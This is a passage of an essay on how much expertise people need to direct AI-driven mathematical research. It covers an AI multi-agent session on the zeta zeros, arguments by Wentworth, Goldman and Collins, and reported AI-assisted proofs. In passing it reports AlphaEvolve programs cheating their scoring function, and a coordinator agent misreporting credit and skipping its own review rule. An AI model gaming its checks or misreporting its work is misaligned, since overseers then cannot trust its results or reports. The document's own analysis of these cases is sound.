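All three referees reported that the proof survived, but A and B independently noticed the same false statement in the write-up. A proposed a repair, and a fourth referee, which was allowed to read the earlier verdicts, made it rigorous. Another sub-agent redid the calculation with primes without seeing E2's proof. One referee received only the statement of the inequality behind two thirds and proved it in under two minutes. The paper prints that proof.

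Giving the referees separate jobs made it less likely that all of them would read the easy parts and skim the hard one. They worked independently, so when two found the same gap, neither had copied the other. But they were all instances of Claude and could miss the same errors. They also disagreed about how much the checks had settled. The referee who checked the inequality most sceptically gave it at least a 99% chance of being right, but gave the whole two-thirds theorem only about 40%, because it relied heavily on the earlier calculation with primes. When the final draft was ready, the coordinator wrote that a person should read it next.

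Alpöge and Furman then examined the paper, as did two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston. Anthropic reports that Claude and a staff member, Eric Easley, also produced a Lean proof that passes the comparator. The Lean statement uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so a person has less to check. Confidence in the theorem therefore no longer depends on how well the referee agents checked it.

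Claude's history of the session is less reliable than the theorem. The coordinator credited the fourth referee with the repair that A had proposed. The 10 August version of the paper repeats this mistake, which the session account corrects using the logs. The coordinator also broke its own rule by moving to the next stage before the third referee had reported.

### What to leave open in a brief

Both core arguments came from sub-agents that rejected part of their brief. Referees also departed from their briefs in smaller ways. The fourth used neither of the two repairs the coordinator had suggested, and another disproved a claim in its brief.

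The briefs could be wrong about the route and still be useful because the coordinator had also explained the goal. It told E2 to count negative eigenvalues, but it also asked whether the work could show that a positive share of the zeros are on the line. If the brief had said only "find an upper limit on the number of negative eigenvalues," a sub-agent could have reported that the method gives no useful limit and stopped there, having done its job. E2 knew what success would look like, so it had a reason to keep going with the same matrix.

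The forecasts probably helped too. A sub-agent given the coordinator's forecast can report exactly where its results differ, so the coordinator can revise its plan. But a forecast can also make a sub-agent less likely to try something. E2-pairs might have followed the advice about sums of cubes and found nothing.

It's unclear how much this style of brief contributed to the success, because many of the failed attempts also used it and nobody ran the same session with narrower instructions. The two successes do at least show that a coordinator can be wrong about the method and still get a result, provided the sub-agent has the time and permission to disagree. Fixed statements worked well in the Fermat project, where the main theorems were known to be true, but they make less sense when the coordinator is guessing.

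### What Sumner contributed

Anthropic's session account allows a fairly exact list.

| What Sumner did | What followed |
|---|---|
| Told Claude to resume work on the hypothesis, and pressed it to try despite its doubts | The first wave of attempts, all unsuccessful |
| Offered ideas that grew into three of the early attempts | Three more failures |
| Asked for the steps towards a proof, then told Claude to try them all | The obstruction found by R4 |
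| Asked for more ideas and directions | The brief for E2, and one half |
| Wrote "Push it to ⅔" | The brief for E2-pairs, and two thirds |
| Wrote "Keep going" | Three more lines of work, one of which extended the theorem to related functions |

Anthropic's announcement stresses his encouragement, while the session account calls his part "thin in content and decisive in direction". The paper goes further, calling him its human co-author "in every meaningful sense".

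The session account's description seems the most accurate. Sumner contributed none of the mathematics in the proof, and his three ideas led nowhere. But the obstruction, the one-half result and the two-thirds result each came after he asked for more. After the first day's failures, the coordinator had good reasons to stop, and it had already told him that the ledger contained no partial proof and that believing harder wouldn't change this. It was right about the Riemann hypothesis, but he kept it working long enough to find something else.

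In terms of the four decisions, Sumner chose the problem and, in effect, decided that the work should continue. Claude chose the routes and judged whether the results were real, and mathematicians accepted the proof. Sumner's decisions mattered, but they may not have required much judgement. His request for "more ideas and directions" would suit almost any stuck project. Even the figure of two thirds was one the coordinator had just predicted when he asked for it. A program that sent similar messages whenever the work stalled might have done as well, though nobody has tried this on the same problem.

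His lack of expertise may even have helped. According to Scientific American, most serious mathematicians would never attempt the hypothesis because they would expect to waste their time. That caution is sensible for someone with one career, but less so for a system that can make more than two dozen attempts in two days.

The session still drew on expertise. Claude recalled from its training the theory behind E2's brief, Montgomery's argument, and the inequality that E2-pairs needed. Sumner could direct the work without knowing number theory because the coordinator knew a great deal of it.

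This is also only one case, and the paper describes its advice on running such sessions as based on "a sample of one". Claude wrote the session account from the logs without human editing. According to the account, nobody has independently verified the mathematics in it, as distinct from the paper's. Anthropic developed the model and employs Sumner, and a company has more reason to publish a session that worked than one that didn't. The case therefore shows that this arrangement can succeed, but not how often it does.

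### A design with a mathematician in charge

With Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, a person directs more of the work than Sumner did. A mathematician works with the system to refine the question, then steers several parallel workstreams. Sumner mostly responded after the coordinator had summarised a batch of results, and he could not judge the routes himself.

A mathematician in his place might have saved a lot of time. One who knew the recent work on Montgomery's argument could have posed the two-thirds question on the first morning, instead of waiting for agents to reach it by accident. One who followed E2's work as it happened might also have noticed that the positive eigenvalues were the useful ones. But the same person could reasonably have stopped E2 after fifty minutes, when it reported in its notes that the planned route was empty. We can't tell from the session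 which of these would have happened.

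## Why might directing research require expertise?

Jarred Sumner got a new theorem in a field he didn't know. Several writers have given reasons to expect this to be rare, though most did so before AI systems could do much research. Their arguments concern different parts of a director's job, such as choosing an approach or deciding whether to accept a result, so some could be right even if others are wrong.

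### The client who can't state the request

John Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that people who try to outsource thinking they couldn't do themselves usually end up like the client in a comedy sketch called "The Expert". The client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth was writing about AI alignment, but the argument applies to any field the client doesn't know.

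A client who doesn't know which requests make sense misstates her request and then misreads the answer. Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A model trained only to continue text writes whatever would normally follow that question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so the person who asked trusts the answer, and neither of them notices that it was never a forecast. Developers now train models to answer questions, so the example is dated, but Wentworth expected the real failures to be subtler.

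Trial and error doesn't help, because the client can't see that anything went wrong. She can't simply hire someone better either. Wentworth quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who pointed out that a company without taste can't recognise a good designer. Similarly, people who can't tell expert writing from a good imitation will reward both when they train a model.

Better software might prevent some mistakes. Wentworth tells a story about pilots who kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps, until somebody put a rubber wheel on the gear lever. But that person had to know which mistake to prevent. Wentworth's own remedy is for the client to learn about the field, and he thinks even partial knowledge helps.

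### Executives who couldn't do the work

Jonathan Paulson, in the top-rated comment under the post, objects that this argument would also rule out much of the delegation that already works. He says that most white-collar jobs consist of thinking that somebody else has delegated, and that it is often easier to be confident that work is right than to do it. Apple and Boeing make working phones and airliners, even though Tim Cook couldn't design a whole iPhone and Boeing's chief executive couldn't design a whole airliner.

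Wentworth replied that delegation mostly succeeds when the client could have done the work, when the work is only for show, or when the product is fairly standard, like a simple will. Experts also monitor each other. Placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have some idea of which treatments should work. As for the executives, he thinks the question is whether the boss could do any single piece of the job. He guesses that Steve Jobs basically could and Cook can't, and that this is a major reason Apple hasn't produced anything as important since. He expects Boeing's planes to be "wildly suboptimal all over the place".

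This reply is hard to test because nobody can compare Boeing's planes with the ones a better-informed boss would have built. It also concedes a lot, because if directors who couldn't do the work still get planes that fly, then expertise at the top improves the result but isn't necessary for it.

Another example from the discussion shows that someone may be able to judge a result without being able to judge how to get it. Wentworth's uncle, who works in the septic business, hired someone to write an app to track his customers, and it came out slow and buggy. Simon Fischer, another commenter, said you don't need to write code to notice that. Wentworth agreed, and said his uncle had noticed. But the uncle couldn't recognise a competent developer in advance, and he couldn't afford to pay for one app after another until he found one. AI agents make repeated attempts much cheaper, which would help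 the uncle a lot. It would help less with a product whose faults are hard to notice, such as a drug that damages the liver after ten years.

Steven Byrnes asked why this favours people over AI, since people who can't recognise a good solution to the alignment problem will fail with or without AI systems. Wentworth answered that people can learn to recognise one, and that those who hope to hand over the problem usually haven't tried to understand it. Holden Karnofsky denied that this described him. He called the argument "far from a knockdown", but he wants people to do alignment research now, partly so that they can direct AI systems later. Wentworth and Karnofsky therefore disagree less about whether a director should know the field than about how badly things go if she doesn't.

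Wentworth's exception for standard products fits Sumner's case rather well. Mathematicians have had a settled statement of the Riemann hypothesis since the nineteenth century, so he could hardly misstate it. Someone who asks an AI system to "make AI safe" or "explain ageing" has no settled statement of the problem to rely on.

### Knowing that the parts are enough

A commenter called DirectedEvolution suggested how clients could buy solutions to problems they don't understand. John F. Kennedy could have promised $500 million to any American organisation that landed astronauts on the Moon. He wouldn't have needed to understand rockets, because anyone could see whether the astronauts had landed. Louis XV couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because his doctors had no standard method for testing whether a treatment worked. The commenter concluded that a non-expert can outsource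 any achievable task if she can split it into parts that she can verify and reward.

Meeting that last condition can take a lot of expertise. Suppose a hospital director with no medical training wants fewer patients to die of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She splits the job into a faster blood test, a course for nurses and a larger stock of antibiotics. She can verify each part, and all three are delivered on time. Deaths don't fall, because nobody reads the overnight test results until a doctor starts work in the morning.

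Every part succeeded, but the split was wrong. Splitting a problem assumes that solving the parts will solve the whole, and a doctor who had worked nights on that ward might have said in the first meeting that these parts weren't enough. The director will also find out, because she can count deaths, but only after paying for all the work, so expertise would mainly save her time and money. Expertise matters more when the director can't measure the final outcome either.

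In a formal proof, Lean can check the split, so the director doesn't need to judge it herself. An AI system can propose the split in other fields too, but then somebody has to judge the proposal. Wentworth uses the client from the sketch to consider whether the director could outsource that judgment as well. The client offers to hire someone to design a test for perpendicular red lines and to check the test's design herself, but she would learn more by drawing a few lines on paper.

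### Recognising progress before the end

It is often hard to tell whether a research approach will work until it is finished. Suppose ten approaches look equally good, only one works, and each takes a year to complete. A director who tries them in random order and can't judge unfinished work will need 5.5 years on average. A more experienced director reviews each approach after one month, drops 80% of the bad ones, and has a 90% chance of keeping the good one. If she keeps it, she finishes in about 2.2 years on average.

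Her judgement is worth those 40 months, minus the one-in-ten chance that she discards the answer. But a director with enough cheap AI agents can run all ten routes at once and finish in a year without judging any of them first. Sumner's session worked partly like this. This doesn't work when each attempt is expensive, as in a clinical trial, or when there are thousands of routes. Someone also has to recognise which result is right.

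AI systems may find the judgement needed to direct research hard to learn for the same reason that people do, which is that feedback is infrequent. One commenter on a 2025 post about automating alignment research said that developers struggle to train models on long tasks unless the models get frequent feedback. Agents have since finished much longer tasks, such as the eleven-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but in that case the proof assistant Lean checked every lemma.

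Even frequent feedback can mislead. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suspects that some experimental papers in the field don't measure what their authors think they measure, and says that resolving this takes conceptual work. If that's right, a director who sees a score rise every week may still not know whether the project is making progress.

### Knowledge that people can't write down

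The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. You can pick out a friend's face from thousands without being able to say how. He called this *tacit* knowledge, and he thought scientists use it to choose problems. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates discusses the puzzle that you have no problem to solve if you know what you're looking for, and can't expect to find it if you don't. Polanyi answered that a good scientist can sense that there is something to find before she can describe it.

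In the early 1970s, the sociologist of science Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded with written instructions alone, and every team that built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one.

If this is typical, a director can't put her best judgement into a brief, and an AI system that learned from text may never have acquired it. But fields differ in how much they write down. Mathematicians publish nearly everything another mathematician needs to check a proof, though they usually leave out the failed attempts. Claude used what it had learned in training to choose its routes to the zeta result, so at least some of the judgement must have been in the text it was trained on. In biology, however, a researcher who can tell from the look of a dish that her cells are unwell may never have written down what she sees.

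### Can you judge a field without working in it?

Collins later became interested in how much of a field people can learn just by talking to its members. He and Robert Evans call the ability to do a field's work *contributory expertise*. *Interactional expertise*, a term they introduced in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), is the ability to talk about the work as competently as the people who do it. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that a person can acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time in conversation with a field's members. They think such a person can come to judge technical questions as well as the people who run the experiments, even though she can't run them herself.

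Collins tried this himself. He began spending time with gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s. Years later, a physicist sent seven technical questions to him and another physicist, and nine more physicists read both sets of answers with the names removed. Seven couldn't tell who was who, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

An argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, then the director of LIGO, comes closer to a real decision about running a project than the seven-question test does. LIGO was building gravitational-wave detectors with arms four kilometres long. Collins told Barish that he couldn't build them with confidence until more basic research had explained the noise in a 40-metre prototype. Barish replied that the prototype's noise was already about low enough, and that getting the rest of the sensitivity from arms a hundred times as long was engineering.

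Collins could follow this and argue back, although he had taken his argument from a disaffected LIGO scientist. LIGO went ahead and detected gravitational waves in 2015. If Collins had been in charge and had believed his argument, he might have delayed a project that was on track. But a physicist had made the same argument first, so expertise didn't guarantee the right answer.

Managers can also bring judgement from another field, which Collins and his colleagues call *referred expertise*. Physics World describes it as the general lessons about science that you learn by studying one aspect of it in detail. A LIGO leader gave CERN Courier what looks like an example. Interferometer specialists were used to green lasers on laboratory benches, but the most promising lasers for the project were infrared. The change didn't bother him, and he recruited three outside groups that worked on infrared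 lasers. They became the core of LIGO's laser team. Someone more used to green lasers might have been slower to choose infrared.

This evidence weakens the claim that a director must be able to do the work herself, but it gives much less support to the idea that she can know nothing about it. Managers of very large physics projects usually trained as physicists. Collins had spent years among the people he imitated, and interactional expertise fades without regular contact with practitioners. Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise* also notes that few jobs let anyone learn a field's language without contributing to its work, so most people learn it by working in the field.

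### Choosing between experts

A director who can't judge the work may still be able to judge whoever is doing it. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice, while remaining a novice, could have good reason to believe one of two disagreeing experts over the other. He considers five kinds of evidence.

1. **The experts' arguments.** The novice can't check most of the premises, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman warns that skilled debaters can look better informed than they are. Language models are very good at sounding well informed.
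2. **Agreement from other experts.** This helps if they reached their views at least partly independently.
3. **Credentials and ratings.** These are also the opinions of other experts, in a more formal shape.
4. **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those that drug companies paid for.
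5. **Track records.** Goldman thinks these may be the novice's best evidence.

Counting how many experts agree can mislead if they don't judge independently. Suppose a referee accepts 80% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones, and you start out thinking a proof is as likely to be right as wrong. If one referee accepts it, the chance that it is right rises to 80%. If a second referee independently accepts it, the chance rises to 94%. But if the second referee just copies the first one's verdict, the chance stays at 80%.

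In Goldman's terms, let H be the claim, and suppose expert X believes it. Expert Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A guru's thousand obedient followers don't judge independently, so by Goldman's principle their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that this principle doesn't hold in general. But it's hard to see how it could fail for a second copy of a model that would make the same mistake as the first.

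Track records are more promising because a claim that only experts can judge today may be obvious to everyone later. Goldman's example is an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130. Almost nobody can say now whether it will happen, but on the day anyone there could check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if a novice can't tell what it is.

Novices can judge AI systems by their track records too. You don't need any number theory to see that the agents in the Fermat project were poor at predicting how long their work would take. But a novice can't always tell which track record is relevant. A system that has proved hundreds of known theorems may be poor at choosing new ones to prove, and you might need to know the field to see how different the two tasks are.

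### When the AI system is the expert

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Joshua Clymer (2025) proposes a way for people to train an AI adviser that is more knowledgeable than they are. He is responding to the worry that a model trained on people's approval will only reproduce their mistakes.

In his plan, graders reward a model for responding sensibly to evidence and noticing important uncertainties, not for reaching the conclusion they believe. To limit bias, they avoid questions on which they have strong opinions. They might ask how student loan policies will affect university enrolment, but not whether guns should be legal. Developers train several models in slightly different ways and have them debate. When a hard decision comes up, the models together do the equivalent of many months of human research and give a combined answer.

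Clymer compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who nudge a moving stone without carrying it to the target. He would also test the result by withholding everything published after 2020 and checking whether the models make better forecasts than people and rediscover important findings. This would be a track record in Goldman's sense, and a novice could understand most of it. One of Wentworth's commenters had suggested a similar test, giving an AI only what people knew before Claude Shannon founded information theory and seeing whether it arrived at an equivalent theory. Such tests are much easier to grade because the later findings are already known.

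Clymer's plan requires models to be reasonably honest to begin with and to stay that way on problems too hard for anyone to grade. Clymer admits that either condition could fail. The same training could produce a model that has learned only to look reasonable, which would score just as well. A critic in the comments says the danger is work with faults so subtle that people can hardly tell it from good work. Clymer replies that if people can spot subtle mistakes in training, the models will learn to look for them too.

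Clymer's plan still needs graders who can spot when a model has failed to ask a question it should have. In the earlier example of the liver drug, a grader who never thought to ask why patients had left the trial would give full marks to a model that didn't ask either. The plan reduces the expertise graders need, perhaps by a lot, but they would still need some to grade the easier questions properly.

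AI systems can already choose research approaches well when a good measure of success exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods and data to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all the targeted failures while largely preserving the models' general ability. Public benchmarks already measured these failures, so scores showed which proposals worked, but someone still had to decide that the benchmarks measured the right thing.

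### What would count against each argument

A knowledgeable AI system could split the problem, spot progress and supply intuition about the field for a director who doesn't know it, as Claude mostly did for Sumner. If the system does this well, the project has the expertise it needs even though the director lacks it. But the director still has to decide what to ask for and whether to believe the answer, so Wentworth's argument and Goldman's problem still apply.

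| Argument | Decisions it covers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An ignorant client can't state the request or read the answer | Which problem to attack; whether to accept the result | Non-experts pose new problems themselves, and the answers they accept survive specialist review as often as those experts accept |
| A split is a claim that the parts are enough | Which route to try | Splits approved by non-experts lead to a full answer as often as those approved by specialists |
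| Feedback comes late | Whether progress is real | Specialists who read half-finished projects predict the successes no better than outsiders do |
| Much of the skill is tacit | Which problem to attack; which route to try; whether progress is real | People or AI systems that know a field only from text choose directions as well as its practitioners do |
| Novices can't tell which expert to trust | Whether progress is real; whether to accept the result | Novices using Goldman's kinds of evidence pick the right side in expert disputes nearly as often as other experts do |

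Each of these tests compares how often experts and non-experts succeed, so a single case such as Sumner's can't settle any of them.

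## How much expert direction has recent mathematics needed?

The cleanest test of how much expert direction is needed would be to give specialists and non-specialists the same AI system and open problems, and count how often each group succeeded. Most of the evidence so far comes from accounts of single projects, which vary a lot in how carefully they record who decided what. One of the more careful accounts dates from October 2025.

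### A proof in six parts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery*, used a system called AIM to study an elastic material dotted with tiny, evenly spaced pockets of fluid. As the pockets shrink, the material behaves more and more like a uniform one. Mathematicians use *homogenization theory* to find the limit equation, which describes that uniform material. The team wanted this equation and a bound on the error from using it. They proved that the error is at most a constant times √ε, where ε is the spacing between pockets, so reducing the spacing to a quarter halves the bound.

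In AIM, one agent proposes lemmas with proofs, several others check them, and another repairs mistakes. A proof fails if any checker rejects it. Without help, AIM solved two of four research problems and most of a third, but left a large gap in the fourth. The researchers then split that problem into six parts and tried to intervene as little as possible.

| Part | AIM without help | What people did | Result |
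|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the equations by scale | Made algebra mistakes and wandered off the topic | Did it by hand | Correct equations |
| Find the limit equation, using a model of one pocket (the "cell problem") | Set up the cell problem wrongly | Did it by hand | Correct limit equation |
| Show that the limit equation has exactly one solution | Chose suitable theorems | Corrected the details | Complete proof |
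| Show that the limit equation is elliptic, a property the analysis relies on | Gave a nearly complete proof | Also derived the result themselves | Complete proof |
| Bound the error | Used a poor formula and skipped steps | Supplied a better formula, divided the work further and wrote a key lemma | Complete proof after editing |
| Show that the cell problem's solution never changes too steeply | Proposed this property but couldn't prove it | Suggested theories to try and supplied lemmas | AIM proved it |

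AIM did worst on the part the researchers rated easiest. The first part is long but routine algebra. In the second, AIM required the elastic material to keep its volume when deformed, a condition that applies only to the fluid. An expert can spot this error immediately, but a non-expert might have let AIM build the rest of the proof on it.

AIM needed a different kind of help with the error bound. It had approximated the true solution by the limit solution plus a small repeating correction. That correction causes trouble at the outer edge of the material, where the pattern of pockets stops. The researchers gave AIM a formula that switches the correction off near the edge and smooths the limit solution, and AIM's arguments then improved.

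The last part came from AIM. Its proof of the error bound assumed that the solution of the cell problem never changes too steeply, which nobody had proved. The human expert thought this was probably true and asked AIM to prove it. When AIM failed, the expert suggested three mathematical tools without knowing whether any would work, and AIM succeeded with one of them, Schauder theory. Liu and colleagues write that the expert gave AIM only definitions, but the prompts they reproduce also contain lemmas and part of a derivation.

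Specialists made all four decisions in this project, although AIM found one step of the route. Nobody without their training tried to direct AIM, so the study can't show that specialists were necessary. AIM also used models from early 2025, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and newer ones would probably make fewer algebra mistakes.

### Finding out what to ask for

Specialists also directed the work in a study of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and error. The user describes a problem and provides a simple starting program and a function that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve then tries thousands of versions, sometimes over several days.

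Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). All 11 were faculty or senior researchers at universities in the US and Europe. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers. Bäuerle's team interviewed them and studied their messages and experiment logs.

The mathematicians rarely knew at the start exactly what to ask for. One wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible. AlphaEvolve had trouble because the score only counted planes and didn't show how close an attempt was to succeeding. The mathematician asked about partial scores, but warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested giving credit for partial solutions, with a heavy penalty for each missed edge. This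 suggestion combined the mathematician's understanding of how much a near miss was worth with the team member's knowledge of what kind of score AlphaEvolve could use.

A poorly designed score can also reward cheating. One program redefined the length of a list. Before each experiment, another agent checked for known tricks, but new ones kept appearing. One user said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." So people had to keep deciding whether progress was real. One mathematician, who knew the interesting results began around −0.5, watched a run approach that value and judged it would never get there. Another couldn't tell whether a good result came from luck or a new strategy.

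The study shows that choosing a problem can take many rounds of revision. It can't show how much of that revision a non-mathematician could have done, because none took part. Much of what the users learned was about how AlphaEvolve behaves, which a programmer with little mathematics could also learn. The participants had help from the developers and no strict limits on computing, and they worked on problems where software could score the answers.

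### Ten questions without an expert in the loop

First Proof, from February 2026, came closer to testing AI systems on their own. Eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their research. They had already proved each answer in about five pages or less, but kept the proofs encrypted for about a week while others tried to solve the questions.

Google DeepMind entered an agent called Aletheia, which ran without human help. It gave proofs for six of the ten questions, and a majority of the experts who assessed them judged all six correct, with some disagreement about one. OpenAI initially thought six of its model's answers were probably correct, but later accepted that one was wrong. Its staff gave the model no proof ideas, but they sometimes suggested retrying a strategy that looked promising, and for some questions they chose the best of several attempts.

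These results show that even AI systems using models now several generations old could find their own route to some research findings. But the mathematicians had already chosen the questions and stated them precisely. They had also made sure that each had a fairly short answer, whereas a researcher who picks a new problem doesn't know whether it has a short proof, or any proof.

### Alpöge's route to the Riemann hypothesis

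On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a four-page note on his website, along with about 17 million lines of Lean. A proof had still seemed far away that August, when Jarred Sumner's agents raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line to 67.2%.

Alpöge, one of the two mathematicians who took responsibility for the August theorem, is about as far from Sumner's position as possible. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, he finished at the top of his class at Harvard, has a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton, and said after graduating in 2014 that his dream was to solve this problem. He joined Anthropic about two years before the announcement.

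His approach builds on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in an easier setting, where the task is to count the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov's method is to build a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 60 has at most 60 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a triple zero, there are at most 20 solutions. To show that a zero is repeated, you check that the polynomial's derivative is zero there too. This step fails for the original hypothesis because whole numbers don't have derivatives.

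thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how they got around this.

1. Alpöge had been working with Claude on combining two different ideas from a simpler "toy" problem. One of these ideas was new and gave a very simple proof of a famous result related to the hypothesis.
2. He guided the work to a setting for the full problem that resembled the toy one.
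3. The ideas from the toy problem led them to consider a chain of *theta lifts*. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another with different symmetries. Each lift in the chain does the job of a repeated zero.
4. Claude worked out how long the chain should be.

The last step concerns the sum you get by adding the logarithm of the prime for each prime power up to some number X. Up to 10, those powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the sum is about 7.8. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to saying that this sum always stays within roughly √X of X. Claude suggested √X as the length of the chain, so for X = 1,000,000 there would be 1,000 lifts. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and he counted dozens of similar moments.

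He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." A timeline in his note runs only from October to 16 November, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role by telling Claude which ideas to explore. In a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces, he compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Strogatz's view fits the first two steps of Alpöge's account well, but it's less clear who thought of the theta lifts. Alpöge writes that the earlier ideas "led us" to them, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he found the substitute for Stepanov's repeated zeros and Claude found the length of the chain.

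This account comes entirely from a four-page note that one of the two participants wrote for an announcement. Sumner's session has a much fuller record. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that the note doesn't specify which version of Claude Alpöge used. Nobody can check who had which idea the way anyone with enough computing power can check the theorem.

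### Seventeen million lines

The evidence for the theorem itself is much stronger. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof, as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it. The checks involved much more than a single run of Lean.

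- **The statement.** Two separate comparison tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis, which Alpöge had not written for the occasion.
- **The code.** Dozens of people rebuilt it without errors, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log showing that all 175,187 modules compiled and passed Lean's kernel, and that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.
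- **The checkers.** Several independent programs also accepted the proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect one. They read an export containing no runnable code, so nothing malicious in Alpöge's files could interfere.

*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some further checks were still running on 22 November, including a second pass by Lean's own kernel over the complete export. A physics graduate student has publicly claimed that the code doesn't prove the hypothesis, but Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, finds that the experts still consider the proof sound.

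The code also proves a more general version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to count primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ... The proof doesn't cover the broader families of functions for which mathematicians expect a similar result, though Alpöge thinks the method will extend to some of them. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

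### A proof that nobody has understood

No person yet understands the whole argument. The code is too long for anyone to digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Alpöge thought a full written version would be unreadable, so he didn't release an ordinary paper. He admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and he warns that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He intends to learn the argument and write it up properly. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has already drafted an explanation of some of the methods.

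Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Conrad isn't a neutral observer, because his former student Alessandro Masullo had been working on a different proof, but others share his concern. Terence Tao said, "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. But holding the result back would have kept other mathematicians from studying it, and they can check the code while they wait for an explanation.

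Alpöge accepted steps he couldn't judge himself. His expertise helped choose the problem and the setting, but by the end he relied on Lean to check whether the argument was right. A non-mathematician could have relied on Lean in the same way, provided someone had confirmed what the final statement meant.

Sumner's session is the closest thing to a comparison. He also asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, offered mostly encouragement, and got a different theorem. Alpöge knew the field, chose a promising setting, and got the proof. Expertise may explain the difference, but Alpöge's project also went on for weeks, while Sumner's session lasted little more than two days, and it may have used a better model. We don't know what Sumner would have got if he had kept encouraging Claude until mid-November.

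Masullo worked without AI. He had spent almost 12 years on his proof and had a draft of more than 900 pages when Alpöge made his announcement. Conrad considers the draft credible and without major gaps, but Masullo says it isn't ready for submission. He avoided AI partly because he worried that a model might use his ideas without giving him credit.

Many mathematicians had expected AI to take longer to help settle the hypothesis. Shortly before the announcement, Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI.

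### Two results on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Another of the Clay Institute's prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point. The official problem also allows a solution in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and the results of September 2026 used such a force.

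On 8 September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University described his progress with Alpöge, and hours later OpenAI announced that it had solved the problem. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Buckmaster and Alpöge were following a research programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. So people had chosen at least the broad route before Buckmaster and Alpöge began. On 20 November, the same day as the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

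It's harder to say who directed OpenAI's effort. The company said its AI agents had resolved the problem, but the European Mathematical Society (2026) credits a "team of mathematicians and machines" and notes that they built on decades of work by others. Both descriptions could be true. The agents might have found every step after a mathematician told them which programme to follow, or they might have picked the programme from the literature themselves. OpenAI formalized the result in Lean, which is good evidence that the proof is correct but doesn't show who directed the work.

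The people involved also disagree about credit. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a coauthor because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Both companies have a lot at stake, so an independent record of the prompts and the agents' work would be better evidence than either side's account.

### Results with little reported steering

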